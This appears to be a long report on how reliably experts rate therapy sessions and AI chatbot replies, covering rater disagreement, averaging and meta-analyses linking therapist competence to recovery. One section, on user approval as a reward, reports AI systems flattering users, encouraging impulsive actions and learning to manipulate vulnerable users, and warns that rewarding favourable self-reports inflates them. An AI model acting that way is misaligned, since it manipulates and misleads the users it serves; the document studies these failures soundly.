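| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
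| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Every factor had an ICC below 0.40, a level researchers commonly call poor. The ICC for all the ratings pooled was 0.269.

The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies to users with hallucinations, suicidal thoughts, self-harm or delusions. For hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, scores differed from the three psychiatrists' mean by an average of 0.60 points. The average difference was smallest for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), at 0.46 points. The gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD was statistically significant but only about 0.14 points.

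In interviews afterwards, each psychiatrist described a different way of judging. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and was fairly content if it couldn't. Psychiatrist B asked whether the user would go on to seek help, so a safe but cold reply that made someone close the chat counted as a failure. Psychiatrist C looked for cultural context and an open statement of what an AI cannot do.

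These standards conflicted on the boundaries factor. C gave high marks only to replies that explicitly reminded the user they came from an AI and not a professional. Few did, and C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, or 92%. A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and was not presented as therapy.

Jafari and colleagues conclude more from some of their statistics than the statistics support. They report that C gave a 2 for boundaries to 96% of the replies that A gave a 4. But C gave a 2 to 92% of all replies, so C's score depended little on A's. They also take the negative alpha to mean that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, the others scored it low. But the ICC for the same factor is slightly positive, so on average the psychiatrists' scores rose and fell together a little. A difference in strictness alone can make alpha negative. If one rater gave every reply a 4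 and another gave every reply a 2, alpha would be about −1, even though neither ranked any reply above another.

Jafari and colleagues read C's high scores on the two harm factors as a sign that C saw the most danger. In their printed rubric, however, a 5 means no foreseeable harm. By that rubric, C found the replies less dangerous than the other two psychiatrists did, but also less empathetic and less clear about their limits.

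### What averaging repairs

Developers usually deal with disagreement by averaging. If raters' errors are independent, some are too high and others too low, and they partly cancel out. Averaging k raters divides the error variance by k and leaves the real differences between replies unchanged. If r is the ICC for one rater, the ICC for the average is therefore

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of the average of several raters from the reliability of one. For the pooled ICC of 0.269, three raters give 3 × 0.269 / (1 + 2 × 0.269) = 0.525, the figure Jafari and colleagues report for the average of their three psychiatrists. Ten raters would give 0.79, and eleven would give 0.80, a common target. Roth's tutors started from 0.42, so the average of all six would be about 0.81. For the boundaries factor, with an ICC of 0.087, reaching 0.80 would take 42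 psychiatrists.

The formula assumes that additional raters resemble those already in the study. If a third of the 42 psychiatrists judged like A, a third like B and a third like C, another 42 with the same mix would produce nearly the same average. But that average would blend three standards into one that none of the psychiatrists holds, and it would change if the team recruited more people like C.

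For example, suppose A and B both score one reply 5 and another 3 on boundaries, while C scores each 2. The averages are 4.0 and 2.7. C has lowered both averages and narrowed the gap, but only A's and B's scores determine which reply ranks higher. If a developer accepted only replies that averaged at least 4, a reply with a 2 from C would need a 5 from both A and B, so C's standard would decide whether most replies were accepted.

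If the developer trained a reward model on comparisons instead, C's main point, that nearly all the replies were inadequate, could be lost. C would have called most pairs a tie, and reward models only rank replies.

### Noise or different standards

Jafari and colleagues argue that their psychiatrists' disagreement is principled and that more calibration would not remove it. Psychiatrist C's scores fit the rule C described, and A, B and C differed in consistent directions. The researchers also fear that agreement after longer training would measure conformity. This worry is reasonable, because the insiders in the 2006 depression trial agreed with each other but not with the outside expert. B said "There's no blood test for a good response," and there may be no single right score for a reply to a suicidal user.

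Three psychiatrists are too few to identify three schools of thought. C's strictness might come from a cultural approach to psychiatry or from C's personal tendencies. The psychiatrists also scored each reply only once, so nobody knows how closely they would have matched their own scores a month later. Without a second rating, it is hard to tell a real standard, which would persist, from noise, which would change. The interviews can't settle the question, because people can give a coherent explanation for scores that were partly arbitrary.

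The calibration also lasted only 90 minutes, whereas Paunov's supervised students had a five-hour workshop and six follow-up meetings. Longer training might have helped, but agreement among Roth's tutors was no higher than 0.42 even after years of annual meetings.

The material made agreement difficult. The psychiatrists saw one message and one reply, and B pointed out that each of them had to imagine the person receiving the reply. Two psychiatrists with the same standard might picture different users and give different scores. The replies may also have been too similar, since they came from four mainstream models and average scores for harm were near the safe end of the scale. When cases differ little, even small disagreements produce a low ICC. Across all factors, a score was on average only about half a point from the mean of the three psychiatrists' scores. But the similarity of the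 replies can't explain the disagreement on the boundaries factor, where A's and C's scores were 1.7 points apart on average.

The wording of the boundaries item may explain part of that gap. The item covers both whether the reply states the AI's limits and whether it recommends professional help when needed. C scored mainly the statement of limits, and A gave more weight to the referral. A reply that did only one of these could reasonably receive a high or a low score.

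Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* and largely fixed it. They sent 15 language models a script of 30 daily messages from an imaginary user who gradually becomes psychotic. Four trained psychology students rated, among other things, whether the model told the user to stop the conversation and seek help. Agreement on this item was low (alpha = 0.17), because some students counted any referral to a professional and others counted only advice to step away from the chatbot. The researchers split the item in two. Two coders then independently rated a sample again, and kappa was 0.90 for advice to step away and 0.68 for referrals. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the number of raters and the statistic had changed, but the improvement is too large to dismiss.

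Narrower questions can also help on suicide risk. *VERA-MH* (2026) reports that practising clinicians reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 on an evaluation with tightly structured items. This is evidence against the idea that experts inevitably disagree about such cases, but it doesn't entirely refute Jafari and colleagues, because a rubric can produce agreement by settling the disputed question in advance. If raters are asked only whether the reply states that it comes from an AI, A and C will probably give the same answer, but they may still disagree about whether a good reply needs to include that statement.

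The evidence that the psychiatrists held different standards is therefore strongest for boundaries, where C described a definite rule and the scores follow it. For the other factors, noise, ambiguous wording and similarity among the replies could account for much of the disagreement. Researchers could test this by having the same psychiatrists score some replies twice and by recruiting several raters who hold each standard. If C gave the same low scores again, and other psychiatrists with C's views also scored those replies low, training would be unlikely to remove the difference.

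### Keeping disagreement in the training signal

When annotators' standards differ, averaging loses information that a developer may need. Suppose half the annotators want a disclaimer and choose the reply that has one 88% of the time, while the other half choose it 12% of the time. Overall, each reply wins half the comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry model gives them equal scores, as it would if nobody cared about disclaimers. Separate models for the two groups would show a two-point lead for the reply with the disclaimer in the first group and for the reply without it in the second.

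Jafari and colleagues recommend that developers measure agreement on each factor before deciding how to combine the ratings. Averaging is fine where agreement is adequate. Where it is not, they suggest asking experts to state their standard before they begin and storing it with every score. This takes little effort and lets developers see later which standard favoured which reply. It won't help much if experts do not follow the standard they state. It can also preserve mistakes. If the four students' first attempts in Sterna's study had been treated as four philosophies, a misunderstanding would have stayed in the data. Developers therefore need to fix ambiguous items first.

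Another method is jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022. Developers train a model to predict how each annotator would judge a new reply, then choose a "jury" of annotators whose predicted verdicts they will use. They can change the jury without collecting new ratings, and everyone can see who was on it. But the model needs many informative ratings from each person. It could get 92% of C's boundaries scores right by always predicting 2, without learning what C was looking for.

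Developers can also give contested ratings less weight in training. This protects the reward model from noise, but if the disagreement reflects real differences in judgement, the model learns less about the topics on which experts disagree most, which in Jafari's data include suicide and psychosis. Developers can instead treat disagreement as a warning, and have a person review such conversations or make the AI behave more cautiously in them. Human review is expensive, and caution favours some raters' views over others'. A might welcome a cautious reply that B would consider cold enough to drive the user away.

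All these methods leave developers with a choice, because the model has to send the user one reply. For a crisis line, they might give more weight to A's concern with immediate danger. A general chatbot can't tell in advance whether the next user is in crisis or curious about coping with stress, so no fixed weighting will suit everyone.

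## Choosing whose judgement counts: therapist, supervisor, patient or outsider

The three psychiatrists who disagreed about chatbot replies had all read the same text and had nothing to gain from a high rating. People who rate therapy often judge from different evidence, have something to gain from a high rating, or both. The table compares the four usual sources of a rating.

| Rater | What they can observe | What may sway them |
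|---|---|---|
| Therapist | Every session, and the reasons for each decision | Pride, self-doubt, or a job that depends on the score |
| Supervisor | Many cases over months, though often only through the therapist's account | A working relationship with the therapist, and a share in the training |
| Patient | Every session, and life between sessions | Gratitude or disappointment, and little other therapy to compare it with |
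| Outside observer | A recording, usually of one session or a few | Little, unless whoever pays for the rating wants a particular result |

### Therapists who rate themselves

In everyday practice, the therapist's own judgement is often the only one available. Walfish, McAlister and colleagues (2012), in *An Investigation of Self-Assessment Bias in Mental Health Providers*, asked 500 private practitioners how their skills compared with those of others in their profession. The 129 who replied placed themselves at the 80th percentile on average. A quarter placed themselves at the 90th or higher, and nobody below the 50th.

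Only about a quarter of the practitioners replied, so these answers could in principle be accurate if nearly all the replies came from the better half of the profession. The respondents' estimates of their clients' progress are harder to defend. On average, they believed that 77% of their clients improved and fewer than 4% got worse. Walfish and colleagues cite a study of 6,000 patients in routine care in which about a third improved and 8% got worse. They did not measure outcomes for the respondents' own clients, so the comparison is indirect.

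Therapists are more likely to flatter themselves when asked about their overall skill than when asked to score a particular recording. Brosan, Reynolds and Moore (2008), in *Self-Evaluation of Cognitive Therapy Performance*, had 22 therapists each score a recording of one of their own sessions on the CTRS. An expert who knew nothing about the therapists scored the same recordings. Therapists who gave themselves higher scores tended to get higher scores from the expert too, but on average the therapists overrated themselves, and the less competent ones did so the most.

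That last result may be partly an artefact, because the expert's scores also decided who counted as less competent. Any single rater makes errors, and therapists whom the expert underrated were more likely to be put in the less competent group, where their self-ratings would then look inflated.

*An investigation of the accuracy of therapists' self-assessment of cognitive-behaviour therapy skills* (2012) found the opposite bias, with 64 trainees marking their own sessions lower than their supervisors did. The more competent trainees accounted for the gap, while the less competent ones roughly agreed with their supervisors. Trainees who know that someone else will mark their work may be more cautious than qualified therapists. But the supervisors may also have been more generous than Brosan's expert, and comparing their marks with the trainees' can't show whether the trainees were modest or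 the supervisors lenient.

The accuracy of therapists' self-ratings may also depend on the treatment. *Assessing fidelity to family-based treatment* describes a study in which therapists' ratings of their own family therapy matched those of trained observers. The therapists' ratings of their use of CBT and motivational interviewing (a style of conversation that draws out people's own reasons for changing) agreed poorly with the observers' ratings, and nobody has explained the difference.

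Where experts are scarce, colleagues may be better judges of a therapist's sessions than the therapist is. In *Improving the scalability of psychological treatments in developing countries*, lay therapists in Goa, India, scored their own sessions and each other's over three stages of a programme that taught two treatments. At every stage, the average scores from both the therapists and their colleagues were higher than the experts', but the colleagues' were closer. In the first stage of one treatment, the experts' average was 1.72, the colleagues' 1.88 and the therapists' own 2.02.

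### Leniency and halo in supervisors' ratings

Supervisors can follow a trainee for months, with easy and difficult patients, and see how the trainee treats colleagues. *Evaluation of Psychology Practitioner Competence in Clinical Supervision*, a review of research on supervisors' evaluations, reports that directors of training once ranked them above 36 other measures of training quality.

The review nevertheless concludes that leniency and the halo effect Young and Beck warned about both distort these evaluations. Lenient raters give nearly everyone higher marks than their work deserves. Together, the two errors produce reports in which most trainees do well and each gets similar marks for every skill.

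In one set of 291 reports on 131 trainees, a single general factor accounted for much of the variation across 11 areas of competence. Some trainees may be good at everything. But if supervisors were detecting a lasting general ability, marks from one placement should predict marks from the next, and in other studies they did not.

Supervisors also agree poorly with outsiders. In one study, supervisors' ratings of trainees' counselling skills had a correlation of 0.12 with experts' ratings of a single recording. The supervisors had seen far more than that recording, so either group could have been more accurate. In another study, both groups judged the same material, and the correlation was still only 0.24. Some of that disagreement would occur between any two raters, since even experienced tutors using the CTS-R agree only moderately.

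Correlations between raters ignore differences in strictness, so researchers have to compare average scores to detect leniency. *Correspondence of motivational enhancement treatment integrity ratings among therapists, supervisors, and observers* (Martino, Ball and colleagues, 2009) compared the three groups' ratings of therapists in community drug treatment programmes. All three groups agreed reasonably well on whether the therapist had used several basic techniques, but therapists and supervisors rated adherence and competence more favourably than observers did. The observers had less reason to be lenient, though their lower ratings were not necessarily more accurate.

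Supervisors have good reasons to judge trainees kindly. They support people who are often anxious and still learning, and a harsh verdict can damage the relationship their teaching depends on. *Evaluation of Psychology Practitioner Competence in Clinical Supervision* points out that psychologists don't trust a research supervisor to examine a student's doctoral thesis objectively, yet they often let the clinical supervisor alone decide whether the same student is fit to treat patients. Outside examiners would be expensive. By one British estimate, two examiners would have to watch 19 recordings to judge a trainee reliably.

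### Whether supervision helps

Supervisors may help therapists improve even if their ratings are biased. The meta-analysis by Schreyer and colleagues, which found a small and uncertain benefit for patients' symptoms, also pooled results for therapists' competence and for the alliance. Supervised therapists scored 0.95 standard deviations higher on competence and 1.12 higher on alliance than passive comparison groups, such as therapists without supervision. When the comparison group received another form of supervision, the differences shrank to 0.12 and 0.05. Different kinds of supervision may therefore help about equally, although many of the trials compared only technical variations, such as live feedback on a screen with later feedback on a video.

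The two large effects come from three and four comparisons, and the true effect on competence could plausibly be anywhere from 0.14 to 1.76. When all the comparisons were combined, neither effect was statistically significant. Schreyer and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as very low for competence, alliance and symptoms.

Therapists' scores seem to have improved more than patients' symptoms did, as one would expect if supervision partly teaches therapists to do what raters reward, but the evidence is too weak to establish this. Some trials measured competence by self-report or tests of knowledge, and scores on these can improve without any change in the sessions. The effect on patients may also be larger than it looks. In one trial, researchers randomly chose which patients each therapist would discuss in supervision. What therapists learned could have helped their other patients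 too, which would have hidden a benefit.

### Three accounts of the same therapies in Stockholm

*Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* collected ratings from patients, therapists and observers and compared them with treatment outcomes. The researchers recruited 29 therapists at two public outpatient clinics in Stockholm. Nearly all were licensed psychologists, and they averaged 2.4 years' experience of CBT. Between 2018 and 2020, 23 of them treated 85 patients for depression, obsessive–compulsive disorder, post-traumatic stress or another anxiety disorder. More than nine in ten patients had several diagnoses.

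To measure adherence, the researchers wrote a scale of 26 common CBT techniques and procedures, each scored from 0 (not at all) to 4 (to a very high degree). Patients and therapists rated the whole treatment after it ended, while experts rated only the fifth session, after listening to a recording of it.

| Average score (0 to 4) | Patients | Therapists | Observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting homework | 3.88 | 3.68 | 3.43 |
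| Setting an agenda | 3.47 | 2.97 | 2.57 |
| Summarising during the session | 3.32 | 1.91 | 0.83 |
| Evaluating the session | 3.07 | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| *Whole scale* | *3.37* | *2.70* | *2.13* |

The researchers described adherence as high when rated by patients, moderate to high when rated by therapists, and moderate when rated by observers. They warned against comparing the observers' scores directly with the others, because no single session contains every technique. They therefore calculated the observers' overall score from all the items that apply to every session, such as setting an agenda, but only the two highest-scoring items in each of three groups of techniques. The comparison is fairer for summaries and session evaluations, which CBT therapists are supposed to include in every session, and the ratings for these still differed widely.

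Patients may have had a different standard. Someone new to therapy might count one "So you felt ignored?" as a summary, whereas an expert listens for repeated summaries that the patient helps to make. Patients may also have wanted to be nice, although the researchers had told them that the therapists would not see their ratings. These therapists rated themselves lower than their patients did, which is an exception to the idea that self-ratings are always inflated.

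The therapists' ratings also varied surprisingly little from patient to patient. Differences between therapists accounted for 66% of the variation in self-ratings, but only 9% in patients' ratings. When asked about a particular patient, therapists seem to have partly reported how they think they work in general. Both percentages are imprecise because there were so few patients per therapist.

The researchers measured competence separately, before the treatments began. Each therapist conducted a 45-minute session with a psychology student who played a patient with panic attacks and depression. Everyone faced the same case, so nobody could look skilful because of an easy patient. Other experts scored videos of the sessions on the CTS-R. The average was 40.5 out of 72, and 22 of the 29 therapists reached the pass mark of 36. It is uncertain how well performance in a role-play reflects work with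 real patients.

On the questionnaire for their main diagnosis, 54% of patients improved by more than measurement error could explain, including 32% who recovered. There was no untreated group, so some of them might have improved without treatment. The researchers concluded that neither adherence nor competence was associated with how much patients improved.

The researchers acknowledge that their study was too small to rule out a modest association. Power and colleagues report a correlation of 0.17 for competence in one group of studies. A study would need about 270 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of that size, even if every patient had a different therapist. The Stockholm study's evidence on competence came entirely from one role play for each of 23 therapists.

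Two results also complicate the conclusion. Therapists' ratings of adherence were significantly related to change in the main symptoms, and patients' ratings to change in daily functioning. The researchers dismissed both effects, of 0.03 standard deviations, as negligible. But an effect that small could not have reached significance with so few patients. The figure is probably the effect of one extra point on a scale that runs to 104, so the difference between a high and a low rating could matter. Still, the researchers tested three sets of adherence ratings against five outcomes, so one or two significant results might have arisen by chance. Patients and therapists also gave their ratings after treatment, when they knew how it had turned out. The ratings of observers, who did not know, were not significantly related to any outcome.

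Outside observers also need patients who agree to be recorded. Of the 38 people who declined to take part, 18 said recording made them uncomfortable, including four who mentioned social anxiety. Observers may therefore never hear some of the patients who are hardest to put at ease.

### The same sources in AI training

AI developers can draw on similar sources. Users rate responses with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, as a patient might rate a session. A model can describe its own work, as a therapist might. The developer's staff and paid graders are in the supervisor's position, and outside evaluators are in the observer's.

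A model's account of its work is easiest to use when someone can check it. A developer can check a coding model's report that a program passed its tests by running them. No such check exists for a model's report that it comforted a user, and training that rewards favourable reports will produce more of them whether or not the comfort improves.

The developer's graders can see training records and unreleased versions, but their employer wants to launch the product. Outside evaluators have less at stake in the launch but usually have less access. If they test only single prompts, they will miss problems that develop over weeks of conversation. The Stockholm experts were similarly limited because they heard one session from a treatment that typically lasted 18.

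### When users' approval became a reward

An episode in April 2025 shows what can happen when these sources disagree. On 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Among other changes, developers had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published the following month, reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

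Before OpenAI launched the update, its own tests had looked good, and a small group of users seemed to like it. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they had only their impression to go on, because none of the tests used to approve the launch specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the favourable results and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

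OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. This explanation is plausible, but it is a self-assessment by a company with a reputation to protect, and OpenAI published no experiment that separated the effects of the new reward from those of the other changes.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else appropriately, a problem that would barely show in average approval.

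*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a reward of this kind on real users. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which replies would receive a "love" reaction, then trained a policy partly on its scores. Love reactions rose by 28% in a live trial. But pushing for more of them also made the policy more likely to exploit the reward, so the researchers had to balance the reward against other objectives.

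*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. A sycophantic model left participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated its replies as better and were more willing to use it again. A reward based on these ratings would therefore have favoured the model that made people less willing to repair the relationship. The experiments measured intentions, so they do not show whether anyone's relationships suffered.

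### What only the patient can report

Developers should still pay attention to users. A thumbs-up resembles a patient's opinion of the therapist, but patients also report their own symptoms. Only they know whether they dread the morning or spent last night worrying, even if an expert has a perfect recording of the session. Every outcome measure in the Stockholm study was a questionnaire that patients filled in about themselves.

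Users' knowledge varies in the same way. Someone who asks whether two drugs are safe together can judge whether the answer was clear, but a pharmacist can better judge whether it was right. Someone who asks for help with loneliness knows best whether they feel less lonely a month later. A thumbs-up given seconds after the reply comes too early to record that, so developers would have to ask again. Gratitude can bias the later answer too, but less so if developers ask how often the person felt lonely last week than if they ask how good the chatbot was.

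## Testing ratings against patients' recovery

Researchers can compare the ratings with patients' outcomes, no matter who does the rating. Dozens of teams have done so. In four meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, the association ranged from none to modest.

### From a rated session to a correlation

In a typical study, raters who had no part in the therapy score some of the recorded sessions, and the researchers calculate how closely the scores follow the patients' improvement. The studies that Power and colleagues pooled had an average of 16 therapists and 90 patients, and raters listened to roughly a third of the sessions. Power and colleagues excluded role plays and competence ratings by therapists or patients, so the Stockholm competence scores would not have qualified.

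The choice of session matters because a patient's recovery can also affect the rating. Suppose raters hear session 15 of 16. A patient who has recovered by then probably does the homework and talks readily, which makes the therapist look skilful. The rating would then correlate with recovery even if the therapist's skill had contributed nothing. Researchers can reduce this problem by rating an early session and counting only the improvement that comes after it. When a study offered several ratings, Power and colleagues used the one closest to the end of therapy, which recovery is most likely to have affected. They also preferred symptom scores taken soon after the last session, so their results don't show whether the benefits of highly rated therapy last longer.

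Patients of the same therapist tend to have slightly similar results because they are all affected by what that therapist does well or badly. Differences between therapists account for about 5% of the variation in outcome. Suppose six therapists, each with one competence score, treat ten patients each. Every patient shares a therapist with nine others, so the 60 patients provide only as much information about competence as 60/(1 + 9 × 0.05), or about 41, unrelated patients. A researcher who treats them as 60 independent cases will be too confident in the result.

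A likeable therapist may charm the raters and also help patients for reasons unrelated to technique. Researchers can address this with a multilevel (or hierarchical) analysis, which treats patients as grouped under therapists. This also corrects the overconfidence that comes from counting patients of the same therapist as independent. The analysis gives more weight to comparisons between patients of the same therapist, who all experience the same charm. But those patients also share the therapist's lasting skill, so the analysis may miss part of the effect researchers are looking for.

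### Four meta-analyses

*Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome* (Webb, DeRubeis and Barber, 2010) pooled 36 studies, mostly of adults. The average correlation with outcome was 0.02 for adherence and 0.07 for competence, and neither differed significantly from zero. But results varied between studies more than chance would explain. In the five studies that treated depression, the correlation for competence was 0.28, according to *Teacher Competence in Mindfulness-Based Cognitive Therapy for Depression*. The correlation for competence was also stronger in studies that did not control for the therapeutic alliance, so part of what raters scored as competence may have been a good relationship.

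Zarafonitis-Mueller, Kuhr and Bechdolf (2014), in *The Relationship between Therapist's Competence and Adherence to Outcome in Cognitive-Behavioural Therapy*, looked only at CBT. They found that competence had a correlation of 0.24 with outcome, and 0.38 among patients with major depression. Adherence again had no significant association with outcome. Only seven studies measured competence, so the figure for depression comes from seven at most.

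The pattern was reversed in children and adolescents. Collyer, Eisler and Woolgar (2019), in *Systematic literature review and meta-analysis of the relationship between adherence, competence*, found a small but significant correlation of 0.096 between adherence and outcome, and no significant correlation for competence. Nearly half of their 35 studies tested family therapy, and about half dealt with behaviour problems or offending, so the difference from adults may be due more to the treatments than to age.

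Of the 29 studies of adherence, 24 had reported a significant link with at least one outcome. This count makes the link look much stronger than the correlation of 0.096 does, partly because a study that tests several outcomes has several chances of finding a link. Journals may also prefer to publish positive results. Collyer and colleagues found no statistical sign of this, although their test could easily have missed it. Correcting for a moderate bias lowered the correlation to 0.07, and assuming a severe one made it negative.

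Power and colleagues' meta-analysis is the largest, with 62 studies of adults, and the only one of the four to separate simple analyses from multilevel ones. The table shows the main results. The 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the true average.

| Meta-analysis | What raters scored | Results pooled | r | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and colleagues, mostly adults | Adherence | 32 | 0.02 | Includes 0 |
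| | Competence | 17 | 0.07 | Includes 0 |
| Zarafonitis-Mueller and colleagues, CBT | Competence | 7 | 0.24 | Excludes 0 |
| Collyer and colleagues, children and adolescents | Adherence | 29 | 0.10 | 0.06 to 0.13 |
| | Competence | 9 | 0.03 | −0.02 to 0.07 |
| | Both combined | 5 | 0.06 | −0.07 to 0.19 |
| Power and colleagues, simple analyses | Adherence | 37 | 0.06 | −0.03 to 0.16 |
| | Competence | 32 | 0.17 | 0.07 to 0.26 |
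| | Integrity | 4 | 0.15 | 0.06 to 0.23 |
| Power and colleagues, multilevel analyses | Adherence | 8 | 0.04 | −0.18 to 0.25 |
| | Competence | 7 | 0.03 | −0.15 to 0.21 |
| | Integrity | 3 | 0.23 | 0.01 to 0.43 |

Power and colleagues also graded the quality of the evidence behind each of their figures. In the simple analyses, they graded the evidence "high" for integrity and "moderate" for competence and adherence. In the multilevel analyses, they graded it "low" for competence and integrity and "very low" for adherence. These grades reflect confidence in the size of the correlation and do not show that skill causes recovery.

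The association between competence and outcome may remain once researchers allow for the grouping of patients. The multilevel figure comes from only 517 patients, and its interval includes 0.17, so the two results are compatible. Nobody yet knows which is closer to the truth.

The integrity figures are weaker than they look. The three multilevel studies averaged about five therapists each. Studies also used the word "integrity" differently, and some reported measuring it without checking whether the therapy differed from other treatments. Power and colleagues suggest that integrity may matter most for depression and anxiety, but of the seven integrity samples, five were of patients treated for addiction, one was of patients treated for an anxiety disorder, and none were of patients treated for depression.

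Competence was more strongly associated with patients' recovery in this meta-analysis than in Webb's. Power and colleagues suggest that this is because newer studies use better measures, whereas some early ones only counted how often a therapist used a technique. Their data give little support to this explanation, because newer studies found significantly stronger associations only in the small group of multilevel studies on adherence. The competence figure stayed at 0.17 when the studies included only in Webb's meta-analysis were added.

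Later reviews have addressed narrower questions. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy* (2025) pooled trials that compared humanistic therapies with others, and found that adherence made no difference to how the therapies compared. *The Association Between Facilitator Competent Adherence and Outcomes in Parenting Programs* (2023) examined its studies individually. Several linked skilful delivery to better parenting, but a Swedish study found no association with either parenting or children's behaviour.

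### Differences between disorders and treatments

The results for competence varied widely around the average correlation of 0.17. Power and colleagues estimate that about 78% of this variation reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. The correlation was 0.34 for anxiety disorders, 0.25 for depression and 0.06 for trauma. For addiction it was −0.11, though that figure could easily be due to chance. Among treatments, cognitive therapy had the highest correlation, at 0.37, followed by CBT in general at 0.21. The correlation was close to zero for motivational interviewing and for emotion-focused therapy, which works directly on patients' feelings.

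Some of these groups contain few samples. The figure for anxiety comes from five, and its interval runs from 0.00 to 0.60. In these studies, cognitive therapists also tended to treat depression and anxiety, while emotion-focused therapists mostly treated trauma, so the data cannot show whether the disorder or the treatment makes the difference.

Alfonsson and colleagues list seven studies of CBT therapists' competence, of which four found only weak associations with outcome and three found none. This is despite the CTRS having been written for cognitive therapy of depression, where it ought to do well.

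### Studies that complicate the average

Branson, Shafran and Myles (2015) studied 43 CBT therapists and 1,247 patients with depression or anxiety in routine care. They found no linear relationship between therapists' competence and patients' outcomes. But Dagnan, Thompson and colleagues (2024) report in *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation* that the most competent tenth of therapists in that study had better results and the least competent tenth had the worst.

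Raters may be able to recognise excellent and poor therapists but not usefully rank the rest. That would justify reviewing the work of the lowest scorers while ignoring small differences in the middle. However, a tenth of 43 therapists is about four people, whose results might be unusual for many reasons.

A weak straight-line relationship could also produce this pattern. If the correlation were 0.17 throughout and both measures followed a bell curve, patients of the top tenth of therapists would do about 0.6 standard deviations better than patients of the bottom tenth. The difference between the tenth just above the median and the tenth just below it would be only 0.04. A study could easily miss this smaller difference while detecting the larger one.

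Reliable ratings do not guarantee an association with recovery either. *Practitioner competence and clinical outcomes during cognitive behavioural and cognitive-analytic guided self-help* (Power, Simmonds-Buckley and colleagues, 2024) analysed a trial in which 19 practitioners coached anxious patients through a workbook in six to eight weekly telephone sessions. One rater scored 94 recordings on a six-item competence scale, and six other raters, in two groups, rescored 12 of them. The ICCs ranged from 0.85 to 0.99.

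Despite this agreement, competence was not significantly associated with anxiety, depression or daily functioning. Nor did it predict who dropped out or needed further treatment. Patients of higher-rated practitioners finished slightly more anxious (r = 0.16), though this was not significant. They had tended to be more anxious at the start, which could explain the difference.

The reliability figures are probably too high. The researchers chose the 12 sessions to include low, medium and high scorers, which raises the ICC. Scores probably varied less across all 94 sessions, because every practitioner was qualified and closely supervised. The trial was also small. If the true correlation were 0.17, a study of 94 patients would have only about a 37% chance of finding it significant. Patients in guided self-help also get part of their treatment from a workbook, so the therapist's skill may matter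 less than in ordinary therapy.

A study by Dagnan and colleagues suggests that one scale may not suit two treatments. They had sessions rated for 93 adults with intellectual disabilities who received either behavioural activation or guided self-help for depression. Overall, session quality did not predict the patients' depression afterwards, but the relationship ran in opposite directions in the two treatments. Dagnan and colleagues conclude that higher quality went with better results in behavioural activation and worse results in guided self-help. Their printed coefficients appear to show the reverse, because a higher score on the outcome scale means more depression. They had not planned this analysis, and the result only just reached significance, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on either version.

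Ginzburg, Bohn and colleagues (2012) report a more encouraging result in *Treatment specific competence predicts outcome in cognitive therapy for social anxiety disorder*. Five trained raters scored therapists' competence in two sessions per patient, using a scale written for that treatment, and other assessors judged how the patients had fared. In a multilevel analysis, competence significantly predicted both measures of outcome. The study avoided several weaknesses of the others, but it covers only one treatment for one disorder.

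### What a correlation of 0.17 means

The 3% of variation that competence and outcome share sounds negligible, but psychologists sometimes present the same correlation in a way that makes it look larger. In a hypothetical sample of 200 patients, half improve. A hundred have therapists who scored above the median, and the other hundred have therapists who scored below it. If the correlation between being in the upper group and improving is 0.17, the two groups' improvement rates are 8.5 percentage points (half of 0.17) above and below 50%, so about 58 patients improve in the upper group and 42 in the lower.

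That presentation is exact only when both measures are yes-or-no, but competence and symptoms vary by degree. If both follow a bell curve, 55 patients in the upper group do better than the median, against 45 in the lower, so the 58 and 42 exaggerate the difference somewhat. The estimate of 0.17 is also uncertain, and its confidence interval corresponds to between 52 and 58 patients in the upper group doing better than the median.

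Whether a difference of 55 against 45 is useful depends on the decision. Knowing a therapist's rating barely helps to predict one patient's recovery, since it reduces the typical error of the prediction by only about 1.5%. A large health service might gain more. If the therapists' skill causes the whole difference, moving 1,000 patients from the lower-rated half of its therapists to the upper half would lead about 110 more of them to do better than the median.

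Ratings are more informative at the extremes. With the same correlation, about 62% of patients whose therapists are rated in the top tenth would do better than the median patient, compared with 38% for the bottom tenth. This calculation assumes the relationship is equally strong along the whole scale. Many patients of the lowest-rated therapists would still recover well.

### Comparison with the alliance

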